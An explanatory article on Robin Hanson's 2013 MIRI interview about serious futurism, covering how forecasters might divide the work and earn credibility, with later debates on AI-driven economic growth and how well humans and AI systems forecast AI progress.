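# Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism, the 2013 MIRI interview on how to study the future

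## The interview and the question behind it

*Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism* is an interview about how to study the long-term future, particularly the future of artificial intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, interviewed Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI, a small nonprofit that works on the safety of future AI, published the interview on its blog on 1 November 2013.

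The interview is about how to study the future. Muehlhauser wanted to know whether anyone can become an expert on what advanced AI will do to the world, and whether other people could tell such an expert from someone who merely sounds like one. Hanson thinks people can learn a good deal about the future if they put in years of work and divide it sensibly among specialists, but he is much less hopeful that they will get credit for it.

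### The two speakers

Hanson came to economics late. He studied physics at the University of California, Irvine, then physics and philosophy of science at Chicago. He recalls in *AI Progress Estimate*, an August 2012 blog post, that he worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed's AI centre and then in the AI group at NASA's Ames Research Center. In 1991 he presented a paper on probability at the main international AI conference, and someone in the audience asked how it could be AI, since it used math. Two decades later probability was standard in the field. After NASA he took a doctorate in social science at Caltech. He started his post at George Mason in 1999, according to his curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*. In 2013 he was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

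Hanson helped found the study of prediction markets, in which people trade bets on whether something will happen and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. For example, a bet that pays one dollar if a product ships by June might trade at 30 cents, which implies a chance of about 30%. In 1990 he started the first such market inside a company, at the hypertext firm Xanadu, and he later helped design several that US defence and intelligence agencies paid for. By the time of the interview he had spent more than twenty years working on how a group can find out which of its members know something. He was also drafting a book on brain emulations, which came out in 2016 as *The Age of Em*.

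Muehlhauser had no comparable career. He told MIRI (2011), in an interview marking his hiring, that he had studied psychology at university, found he learned faster on his own, and hosted a podcast on which he questioned philosophers and scientists about their work. He joined MIRI as a research fellow in September 2011, and later that year the board asked him to become executive director. He accepted with some reluctance, as he wrote in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015), the post announcing his move to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

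MIRI, the organisation he ran, had two executives and a few operations staff. It raised a little over $1.24 million in 2013, including about $525,000 from a one-off donation. According to its *2013 in Review* (2013), MIRI had shifted its main effort that spring to "Friendly AI" research, mostly mathematical work on how to build an advanced AI that benefits people. Forecasting was a sideline by then, though prioritising the mathematics made sense only if certain forecasts were right.

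### Why MIRI asked

The thing MIRI wanted to forecast was artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. "Human-level AI" means the same here. Nobody had a settled way to tell when a machine would qualify. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), published in August, Muehlhauser went through four possible tests, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty:

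- A program fools half of a panel of judges into thinking it is human over a 30-minute conversation.
- A robot walks into an unfamiliar American house and works out how to make coffee.
- A robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.
- Machines can do the jobs that matter to the economy.

He leaned towards the last of these, which comes from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, but expected to change his mind within twenty years. He was cautious because of the field's history. In 1958 leading AI researchers wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. Machines had since overtaken the best players, but he still thought AGI was several decades away.

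MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*, an earlier post by Muehlhauser, called for training AGI impact experts, people who are good at predicting how AGI will develop and affect society and who can also identify the actions most likely to make its arrival go safely. That is a lot to ask of one person, and the last skill differs from the other two, since someone might foresee a problem accurately and have no idea what to do about it.

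Muehlhauser also explains in the post why he cared so much about recognition. He cites the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who found that people whose peers regard them as experts are sometimes no better than novices at the main tasks of their job, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients or making forecasts. MIRI therefore wanted experts who reliably do better than others on representative tasks, whatever their peers think of them. But Muehlhauser had trouble finding any. He saw little value in the projections of a panel on long-term AI futures convened by the main association of AI researchers, because none of its members was known for having studied AGI's effects. He then conceded that the people who had studied those effects, and knew every argument and counterargument, might be no better at anything beyond knowing the arguments, which would leave MIRI with nobody to defer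 to.

MIRI also looked for evidence in history. As it explained in *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013), its current work should bring benefits decades later, so it needed to know whether people can act today with predictable effects that far ahead. It asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to examine past attempts. One was *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resource depletion. Sinick's first impression was that its long-term predictions had mostly failed and that its authors, the oldest of whom was 31, had no credentials that suggested they would succeed. After reading the book, he concluded that it was careful, made conditional claims, and contained no significant predictions that had turned out wrong. Svante Arrhenius's record was more mixed. More than a century ago he worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, with an equation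 that scientists still use. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected the warming to benefit humanity.

MIRI said it could not draw confident conclusions from these few cases, but they do show why credentials made a poor shortcut. Sinick's check on the authors' backgrounds gave the wrong impression of *The Limits to Growth*, and Arrhenius's mastery of the physics did not extend to the economics.

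Five days before the interview appeared, MIRI staff met with three sympathetic outsiders to debate strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary listing their disagreements. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought that AI short of human level would not have a huge impact on how later AI gets built. He and Dario Amodei, a postdoc there, both thought a system that only answers questions was fairly plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow, thought such a system would be really hard to build. The discussion would have benefited from an expert on the impact of AGI, but none existed.

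### One of sixteen interviews

MIRI published sixteen interviews with outside experts between 1 July and 30 December 2013, and Hanson's was the thirteenth. Other guests discussed the genetics of intelligence, the limits of computer chips, secure software and whether philosophy makes progress.

Muehlhauser liked the format partly because it took little staff time. In MIRI's review of its research that year, he estimated that each interview took only a few hours, compared with 5 to 25 person-hours for a short analysis post and 10 to 60 for an in-depth one. He planned at least four interviews a month for 2014.

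The review gives five reasons for the year's strategic research, including the interviews. Muehlhauser wanted to test MIRI's assumptions against people who might disagree, and to learn things that could guide its decisions. He also hoped to make it easier for outside researchers to contribute, to build relationships with possible future contributors, and to explain parts of MIRI's view to readers. He does not say which of these reasons applied to the Hanson interview, but he probably wanted to hear from someone who might disagree. Building a relationship seems a less likely motive, because MIRI staff had already spent more than fifteen hours commenting on early drafts of Hanson's book, and in 2013 MIRI published a volume of his debates with Yudkowsky.

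Muehlhauser admitted that most of the year's work had only weakly confirmed MIRI's assumptions or slightly shifted its views. He thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question, which means evidence just strong enough to double the odds of one answer against another. An organisation that expects so much work to produce so little evidence has good reason to ask whether serious study of the future is possible, and Hanson was a sensible person to ask. Readers seem to have been less interested. The interview is missing from the review's list of the year's nine most-viewed pieces, which includes a later interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that had about 13,500 page views.

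### Three questions in place of two

Muehlhauser opened by recalling a talk that Hanson had given in 2009, on how society identifies experts and when that works. He then asked what the prospects were for developing AGI impact experts, and whether society would be able to recognise them. Hanson answered by splitting the problem in three:

- What kinds of experts, and what kinds of topics, do existing institutions tend to select?
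- If someone has the time, attention and interest, how far can they acquire expertise on a given subject, AGI's effects included?
- If they did acquire it, how would they convince anybody that they had?

Muehlhauser had asked about recognition as one thing. Hanson improves on the question by separating the habits of universities and the media from the problem facing a person who knows something and wants others to believe it. Hanson says the two overlap, but they call for different remedies, because a forecaster can choose methods that make persuasion easier but can do little about whom universities like to hire.

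Hanson began with the question of learning, which he thought the easiest. He answered yes, because there are "very few topics on which you can't learn more" by working at them. He added that this does not make the work worth doing or mean there is an easy way to convince others of the results. In his view, the academic and media institutions that certify experts mainly pick out impressive people, and an important topic may not be a good one for looking impressive. So someone who understands AGI's effects well may be ignored, while a professor with a newspaper column is heard despite understanding them badly. MIRI could therefore pay to train forecasters and still find that nobody outside its own circle had any reason to listen to them.

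### What "serious futurism" means

Well into the conversation, Hanson said he would love "serious futurism" to become as detailed and specialised as history some day. Muehlhauser said he had been using the same term for the work of futurists who are "trying to figure it out", as opposed to those who meet a demand for morality tales about the future or for hype about exciting gadgets. When he tried to do such work himself, he said, most of what he found had been written to meet those demands, and he had to weed through a lot of it to find anything useful.

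This defines the field by its aim, without requiring accuracy or any particular technique, such as statistics. A wrong forecast can therefore be serious, and a novelist who happens to guess right has not done serious futurism. The definition is open to newcomers but hard to apply to other people's work, because nearly everyone who writes about the future would say they are trying to figure it out. There is a hint of this difficulty in Hanson's reply that there is a world of people "who think of themselves as serious futurists", with whom he had had limited contact.

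### What the interview leaves out

In the interview, Hanson gives no date for AGI and no probability of anything, and his main worked example is about batteries rather than AGI. The only probabilities come from the scientist Vaclav Smil, in a passage that Muehlhauser reads out. Smil asks whether the chance of self-replicating robots taking over the Earth by 2025 is 75 percent or 0.75 percent, and says there is no rational way to tell. Hanson replies by criticising people who declare a subject unknowable after briefly trying the methods they happen to have.

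The interview also doesn't cover takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated online in late 2008 whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, and MIRI (2013) recalled that debate two months before the interview.

Neither man uses the term "base rates", which means how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use base rates to take the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases without modelling the inner workings of the case at hand. A family that wants to know how long its new kitchen will take can ask how long other people's kitchens took, and ignore its own builder's schedule. Hanson comes close to this when he tells would-be forecasters to study how other technologies progressed and how many false starts there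 were. He had also applied the outside view to AI in *AI Progress Estimate* and estimated a wait of probably a century or more, but that doesn't come up in the interview.

It is odder that the interview doesn't discuss prediction markets, which appear only in the biographical note above it. Muehlhauser asks how society could recognise an expert, and prediction markets are meant to solve a similar problem. A trader who keeps beating the market price has shown some skill, with or without a university post. Perhaps neither man raised the subject because a bet on the effects of AGI might take decades to pay out.

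Brain emulations, too, appear only in the note. An emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In his answers, Hanson refers to "my particular scenario" without explaining what it is. He says he was applying the ordinary concepts of social science to it, and that readers of his draft told him it had more detail than they had thought possible.

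## How to learn about the future and divide the work

People need some reason to think that studying the future of AI can succeed before they spend years on it. Muehlhauser suggested to Hanson that scientific training often teaches people that it can't. Scientists who learned from the philosopher Karl Popper that a claim must be falsifiable, or possible to prove wrong by observation, may distrust any claim about 2060 because nobody can test it until then.

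Many risk analysts learn to distinguish risk, to which they can assign a probability, from uncertainty, where they know too little to assign one. Most questions about events decades away would count as uncertainty. Muehlhauser rejects this distinction. As a Bayesian, he treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone should believe something, so even someone who knows very little can assign one.

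Hanson thought that only academics could take either objection seriously. A business owner has to guess what customers will want in a few years, and someone curious about a grandfather's life has to piece it together from whatever survives. Both get used to weighing several possibilities at once without expecting proof.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks claims are worthless unless someone can falsify them, but it is less useful for AI forecasting. The business owner finds out fairly soon whether the guess was right, and the family historian may find a letter that settles the matter, but someone forecasting the effects of AGI in 2013 could expect no such correction for decades. A risk analyst also can't learn from Hanson's examples how to choose a probability, only that people manage to act on rough ones in ordinary life.

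### Smil's two numbers and Popper's stronger argument

Smil asked in his book *Global Catastrophes and Trends* whether a robot takeover by 2025 was 75% or 0.75% likely. He also wrote that if superior machines are only a matter of time, people can only wait to be eliminated. That doesn't follow, since people might still affect when the machines arrive and how they behave.

Hanson's complaint about people who give up on a subject too soon came from his training in physics. As a student, he absorbed the view that social science was impossible, which he suspects rested on about an hour's effort. Someone who has exhausted one method can fairly say so, but to declare that nobody can learn anything about a subject, they would need to understand the other methods too and have tried them for a while. This argument puts the burden of proof back on Smil, but it doesn't help us choose between his two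 numbers.

The year 2025 has since passed without a takeover. That outcome was 99.25% likely under the 0.75% forecast and 25% likely under the 75% forecast, so it favours the lower figure by about four to one. Someone who was undecided between the two should now be about 80% confident in the lower one, which falls short of showing that it was right. The outcome also barely separates 0.75% from 10%, since both made a year without a takeover very likely.

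Popper had a stronger argument than falsification, but it didn't come up in the interview. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will later know, because anyone who could would know it already. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The same difficulty applies to AGI, because a full forecast of how it will work would amount to a design for it.

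But the argument only rules out forecasts of what a discovery will contain. People can sometimes predict that discoveries will keep coming, and how much they will achieve. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the density of transistors on computer chips would keep doubling at a steady rate. The prediction has broadly held for sixty years (Jones, 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*, "AI and Our Economic Future"), although Moore could not have described most of the inventions behind it. Popper also made an exception for conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim about what will happen under certain conditions. Much of the work Hanson recommends is conditional in this way. For example, researchers suppose that a certain machine exists and then work out what it would do to society.

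### From related subjects to a specialism

In Hanson's procedure, a would-be forecaster works out which topics are related to the one they care about, learns what people already know about those topics, and then looks for connections.

Hanson said there are "no shortcuts" to learning about the future. People tend to do their best work after spending a substantial part of their career learning, and a forecaster competes with others who have done the same. Nobody can know twenty fields as well as the best people in each, so a forecaster has to pick some aspect of the future to study and leave the rest to others.

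The main choice is between what is technically feasible and what it would do to society. To judge feasibility, a forecaster needs years with the technology in question, plus some time on the histories of other technologies, including where their innovations came from. To judge social effects, a forecaster needs to know how societies work, which is a separate education. Hanson's example was batteries, and it suggests at least four different jobs:

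- A lithium specialist can say how much better lithium batteries are likely to get, but won't understand graphene batteries very well if those take over.
- A specialist in all kinds of batteries knows the range of designs and can judge what might happen to each.
- A historian of technology trends knows how varied the paths of past technologies were, and how badly a few good years on a chart can mislead.
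- A social scientist works out what the new batteries would mean for everyone else.

The social scientist doesn't have to learn the chemistry, because the other three can hand over a short forecast, such as that by 2035 batteries will store twice as much energy as today's at half the price. Hanson calls this an interface, a term from software, where programmers can work on separate parts of a system if they agree on the few things that pass between them. He advises dividing the work where the fewest questions depend on each other. A device's date, cost and capabilities seemed to him a relatively tight interface.

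People on both sides still have to study the interface. They need to know where the figures come from, which are unreliable or change quickly, and what people tend to lie about. For example, a price that a battery company announces to investors may be closer to a hope than a forecast. A social scientist who takes it at face value will get the social effects wrong, even if the social science is good.

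All this assumes enough people to fill the jobs. Serious futurism had very few in 2013, and Hanson compared working in it to working at a startup. When a few people have many tasks, each has to learn more skills, consider more possibilities, and accept that the goals will keep changing. He thought the shortage of people made this flexibility necessary, though not more productive in itself.

Hanson uses history as his model of a mature field. Historians, like futurists, draw conclusions from many small clues about things they can't observe directly. They have divided the past into periods, places and themes. A newcomer to history can look at earlier careers in an area, see which questions are open, and find out what skills the work demands, while a newcomer to futurism had to guess at most of this.

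### A test case: the 2026 dispute over growth

Economists and AI developers have been arguing about how fast the economy will grow if AI becomes extremely capable, a question that suits Hanson's division of labour well. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept the technologists' view that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue. Yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4–5% as a much more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% now.

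They start with arithmetic. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, which would already be a huge change. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Moll and Imas grant that theory permits this. In a standard textbook model, machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally holds growth back. But they argue that several conditions all have to hold in practice, and that they probably won't:

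- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and little on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The condition about spending matters because the tasks that AI can't do may limit everything else. Jones shows this with a simple example in which output requires both easy tasks, which machines can take over, and hard ones, which they can't. If the easy tasks start out as a share *s* of the economy, and machines then perform an unlimited amount of them, total output rises by a factor of only 1/(1 − *s*). If *s* is 30%, the economy grows by at most 43%.

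Whether this rules out double-digit growth depends on how quickly automation happens. A gain of 43% over ten years adds about 3.6% a year, but the same gain over two years would add almost 20% a year. So Moll and Imas's argument depends on slow automation as well as weak links. Jones expects the weak links to delay AI's effects without preventing them, and thinks growth might eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all of them.

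Other forecasters expect much more growth, or at least consider it possible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15%. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research group Epoch AI, presents a model in which growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks.

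Supporters of explosive growth can also appeal to history. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu argued that growth sped up when people took up farming and again when they industrialized, so another acceleration would have precedents.

Epoch AI's figure depends heavily on investment. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, notes that the model assumes a planner who invests in everybody's long-run interest and would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Five of the largest American technology companies together spent about $450 billion on capital investments of all kinds that year. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

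Moll has bet money on his view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any point through 2033. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. The bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such growth, which suggests that Moll thinks the probability is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher. Hanson also backs the side against explosive growth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on a summary by the economist Arnold Kling.

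### Where the two sides actually disagree

Cunningham thought the dispute was mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about economics. If so, better technical forecasts would resolve most of it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), using a survey that works much like Hanson's interface. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030, and counted an ability as achieved only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. Respondents then forecast the economic effects, all working from the same date, cost and capabilities.

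In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The median was 4.0% among superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments, and 5.3% among people who work on AI or AI policy.

The team then broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth around 2030. Disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3% of it, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16.1%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Giving every economist the same forecast of what the machines can do would therefore leave most of their disagreement in place, which is decent evidence for Hanson's view that social effects need their own specialists.

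The survey is weaker evidence that the interface is as tight as Hanson hoped. The scenarios bundled research, coding and robotics together, so two economists might have seemed to disagree about economics when they were picturing quite different machines. Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the written answers showed a fairly consistent picture. They also suspect that some respondents stuck too closely to the historical growth figures on the survey page.

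Adoption is a harder problem because forecasting it takes both engineers and economists. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, assumed that 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks, which would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got a median estimate of 0.68 points, almost ten times as much. The share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate depends on how reliable the software is, which engineers can judge, and on wages and how firms organise work, which economists can judge.

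### When the economy changes the technology

In Hanson's division of labor, information passes one way, from the people who forecast the device to the people who forecast its effects. This is a reasonable simplification for batteries, although battery sales help pay for better batteries. It may be a poor one for AI, for two reasons.

Training new models is expensive, and AI companies can spend more on it if current models earn a lot or persuade investors that later ones will. Gad Levanon writes in *Economic Outlook* that, in the AI boom in general, profits are funding the next round of investment. The technical forecaster therefore needs to know how much customers will pay before giving a date, but the economist needs that date to estimate how much they will pay.

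The other is that AI can do AI research. Each improvement may then bring the next one sooner, and a forecast of when AI will reach a given level depends on how much research companies have already handed over to it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this feedback will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

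Forecasters can still divide the work, but they have to hand over more than three numbers. The technical team could estimate how capable AI would be at several levels of spending, and the economists could estimate how much spending each level of capability would lead to. The two teams would then revise their estimates until they agreed. Epoch AI puts both halves into one model, which captures the feedback between spending and capability but makes it harder for a specialist in one half to check the other. Korinek and colleagues start from assumed paths of AI progress and derive the economic effects, which keeps the economics easy to examine but leaves open how likely each path is.

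The people needed for this are easier to find than they were in 2013. Karger and colleagues describe separate research fields for measuring what AI can do and forecasting what it will do, alongside a large economic literature on how AI spreads. One survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents, and a panel of specialists now answers forecasting questions every month. AI forecasting has started to look a bit like the field of history as Hanson describes it, with recognisable specialisms and some standing questions. The connections between the specialisms are less developed, as the argument about growth shows.

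### What the work costs

More specialists do not guarantee more agreement. In a 2022 tournament described in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The organisers rewarded clear explanations and shared each side's arguments with the other. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to state the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The essay, written by a sceptic about explosive growth, argues that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people are right not to move much.

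Muehlhauser took a similar view in 2014, when he estimated that one 2:1 update would take ten doctoral theses. At four or five years per thesis, that is 40 to 50 years of work. For someone who put the chance of explosive growth at 20%, the update would raise the figure to 33% or lower it to 11%. He explained in MIRI's review of its 2013 research that easy, strong tests of its assumptions were hard to find, and that people had already made most of the easy discoveries about advanced AI.

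He still wanted more researchers to try, because he thought the stakes were very high. He also recommended "marinating" in related fields without knowing in advance what they would teach, which is close to the first step of Hanson's procedure. Waiting for events takes less work. The quiet end of 2025 shifted the odds between Smil's two numbers by about as much as twenty theses would, on Muehlhauser's estimate, but it came too late to help anyone forecast 2025.

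## How to show that a forecast deserves belief

Someone who has spent years studying the future still has to convince other people that they learned something. Hanson told Muehlhauser that in universities and the media this mostly means impressing them, because employers and readers want to associate with impressive people, and established experts vouch for each other. Using a difficult standard procedure also helps, because outsiders who can't judge the conclusion can still see that few people could have carried out the procedure.

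Forecasters have trouble impressing anyone this way. Their results arrive too late for a correct forecast to do much for its author's career. Historians can show that they have mastered many artifacts, but forecasters have no artifacts from the future to study. Complicated statistics also impress people less than they would in other fields, because nobody can collect new data next week to confirm the result. And people don't like giving up their hopes for the future. Hanson observed that Americans can accept that their country's founders behaved badly, but nobody can prove to them that the future will disappoint them.

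Good and bad forecasters alike might go unrecognised for these reasons, so obscurity is not evidence that a forecaster is good.

### Sex research and the search for aliens

Hanson compared futurism with sex and aliens, which long fascinated the public while academics mostly avoided them. Researchers who take up such a subject have to look clearly different from everyone else who talks about it, or people assume they are no more serious.

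Scientists interested in aliens distinguished themselves from other enthusiasts by searching the sky for radio signals. They had a radio telescope, which the others lacked, and they used signal-processing methods that scientists in other fields already knew and could check. They left every other question about aliens alone. Sex researchers put people in a room and watched them have sex, following the usual social science rules for selecting subjects and recording behaviour. Their technical vocabulary also set them apart from people who just liked talking about sex.

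Standard methods give researchers status, and they also let others repeat the work and find mistakes in it, whatever they think of the subject. But the sex researchers had to set aside almost everything people had said about sex in ordinary conversation, which was a lot of evidence, even if much of it was unreliable. The radio astronomers could only hope to find aliens that transmit signals. In both cases the method determined which questions the researchers could ask, and those were not necessarily the important ones.

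### Data series or social science

Many academic futurists have made a similar trade, according to Hanson, to distinguish themselves from inspirational speakers. They collect data on past technologies or past predictions and extend the series forward statistically. If they have no data series for something, they won't talk about it. Other people can reproduce such a forecast and check it later. A futurist who followed this rule in 2013, though, could have projected the price of computing but not discussed how AGI might change politics.

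In his book on brain emulations, Hanson instead relied on social scientists to recognise that he had applied their concepts well. He called this "risky" and said he had no strong reason to expect it to succeed.

The strategy lets him discuss things that nobody has data on while still exposing him to some criticism. An economist can tell whether he has used a theory of wages correctly, but not whether the scenario will happen or whether a theory that works for human societies would still work in it. The detail that impressed readers of his draft doesn't help answer those last two questions, since each added detail is one more thing that could be false.

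### Scores in place of reputations

In an earlier post for MIRI, Muehlhauser set the standard as reliably superior performance, which doesn't depend on impressing anyone. His model was chess, where highly rated players are better at finding the best move in a given position. An AGI impact expert would similarly have to forecast technology, especially AI, better than other people. He admitted that nobody had found a reliable way to do this over the long term. Forecasters seem to need regular feedback to become good, and long-range forecasts don't provide it quickly.

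He passed on some advice from the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had studied and trained forecasters:

- Give numerical probabilities, so that other people can score them and you can learn from the scores.
- Attach observable signposts to any scenario, so that people can tell whether events are moving towards it or away from it.
- Average the forecasts of many people, because the average usually beats most of the individuals in it.

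The Brier score is a common way to score a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Tetlock had used scores to test whether forecasters with higher professional standing are more accurate. He collected thousands of predictions from political and economic experts and published the results in 2005. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that the specialists barely beat dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock thinks that people often exaggerate how badly the specialists did. By his account, they did better than chance but struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on some topics.

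Even if only the milder version is true, specialists are hardly better than outsiders at forecasting their own subject, so their approval of someone else's forecast is weak evidence that it will come true and can't replace a score. Their approval is still worth having because a competent economist can spot an error in a scenario today, while it might take thirty years for a score to show the same error.

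### What scoring has shown about AI forecasts

People have now scored quite a few forecasts of AI, though over short periods. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

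| Measure | Figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
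| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters did well on the tests of ability, apart from Cybench. The starting figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath look the most out of date, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top scores to 71.7% and 24% soon after the survey came out. Forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, expecting too little revenue and too much public concern. An old starting figure explains some of the revenue error, since the three companies had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times.

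Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well several groups forecast AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. The upper end of that range is three times the predicted time, so "slightly" understates the leaders' optimism.

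Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's estimates, but AI had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

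Todd had argued publicly that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But several of the figures come from a panel in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions, so the ranking is probably right for this period. The questions were not independent tests, because nearly all of them depended on how fast AI was improving. Anyone who always expects fast progress would have scored well on most of them. Sceptics can also point out that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

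The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, followed Horowitz and Tetlock's advice on signposts. In it, AI takes over all coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027, and the story includes many figures that readers can check along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75% with data up to July 2026. Readers can therefore push back the scenario's dates without rejecting it. They still can't tell from these signposts whether automated research will speed up progress as much as the scenario assumes, because most of that speedup comes later in the story.

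### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters with good scores used to be scarce and expensive, but that is changing because AI systems can now do much of the same work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

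On ForecastBench's scale, a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. Forecasts that score 68.9 are useful but far from perfect. Someone could earn that score by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

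The superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and to the superforecasters having worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It adds that AI systems may be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable.

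A contest with live human opponents avoids the problem of old answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. That gap was far too small to be statistically significant, and it was down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so averaging works better if someone first removes the weak forecasters. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes such bots, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in another Metaculus contest on 20 August. So on ordinary questions, the best systems now match top human forecasters and sometimes beat them.

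Hanson's kind of futurism mostly involves conditional questions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new test is under way.

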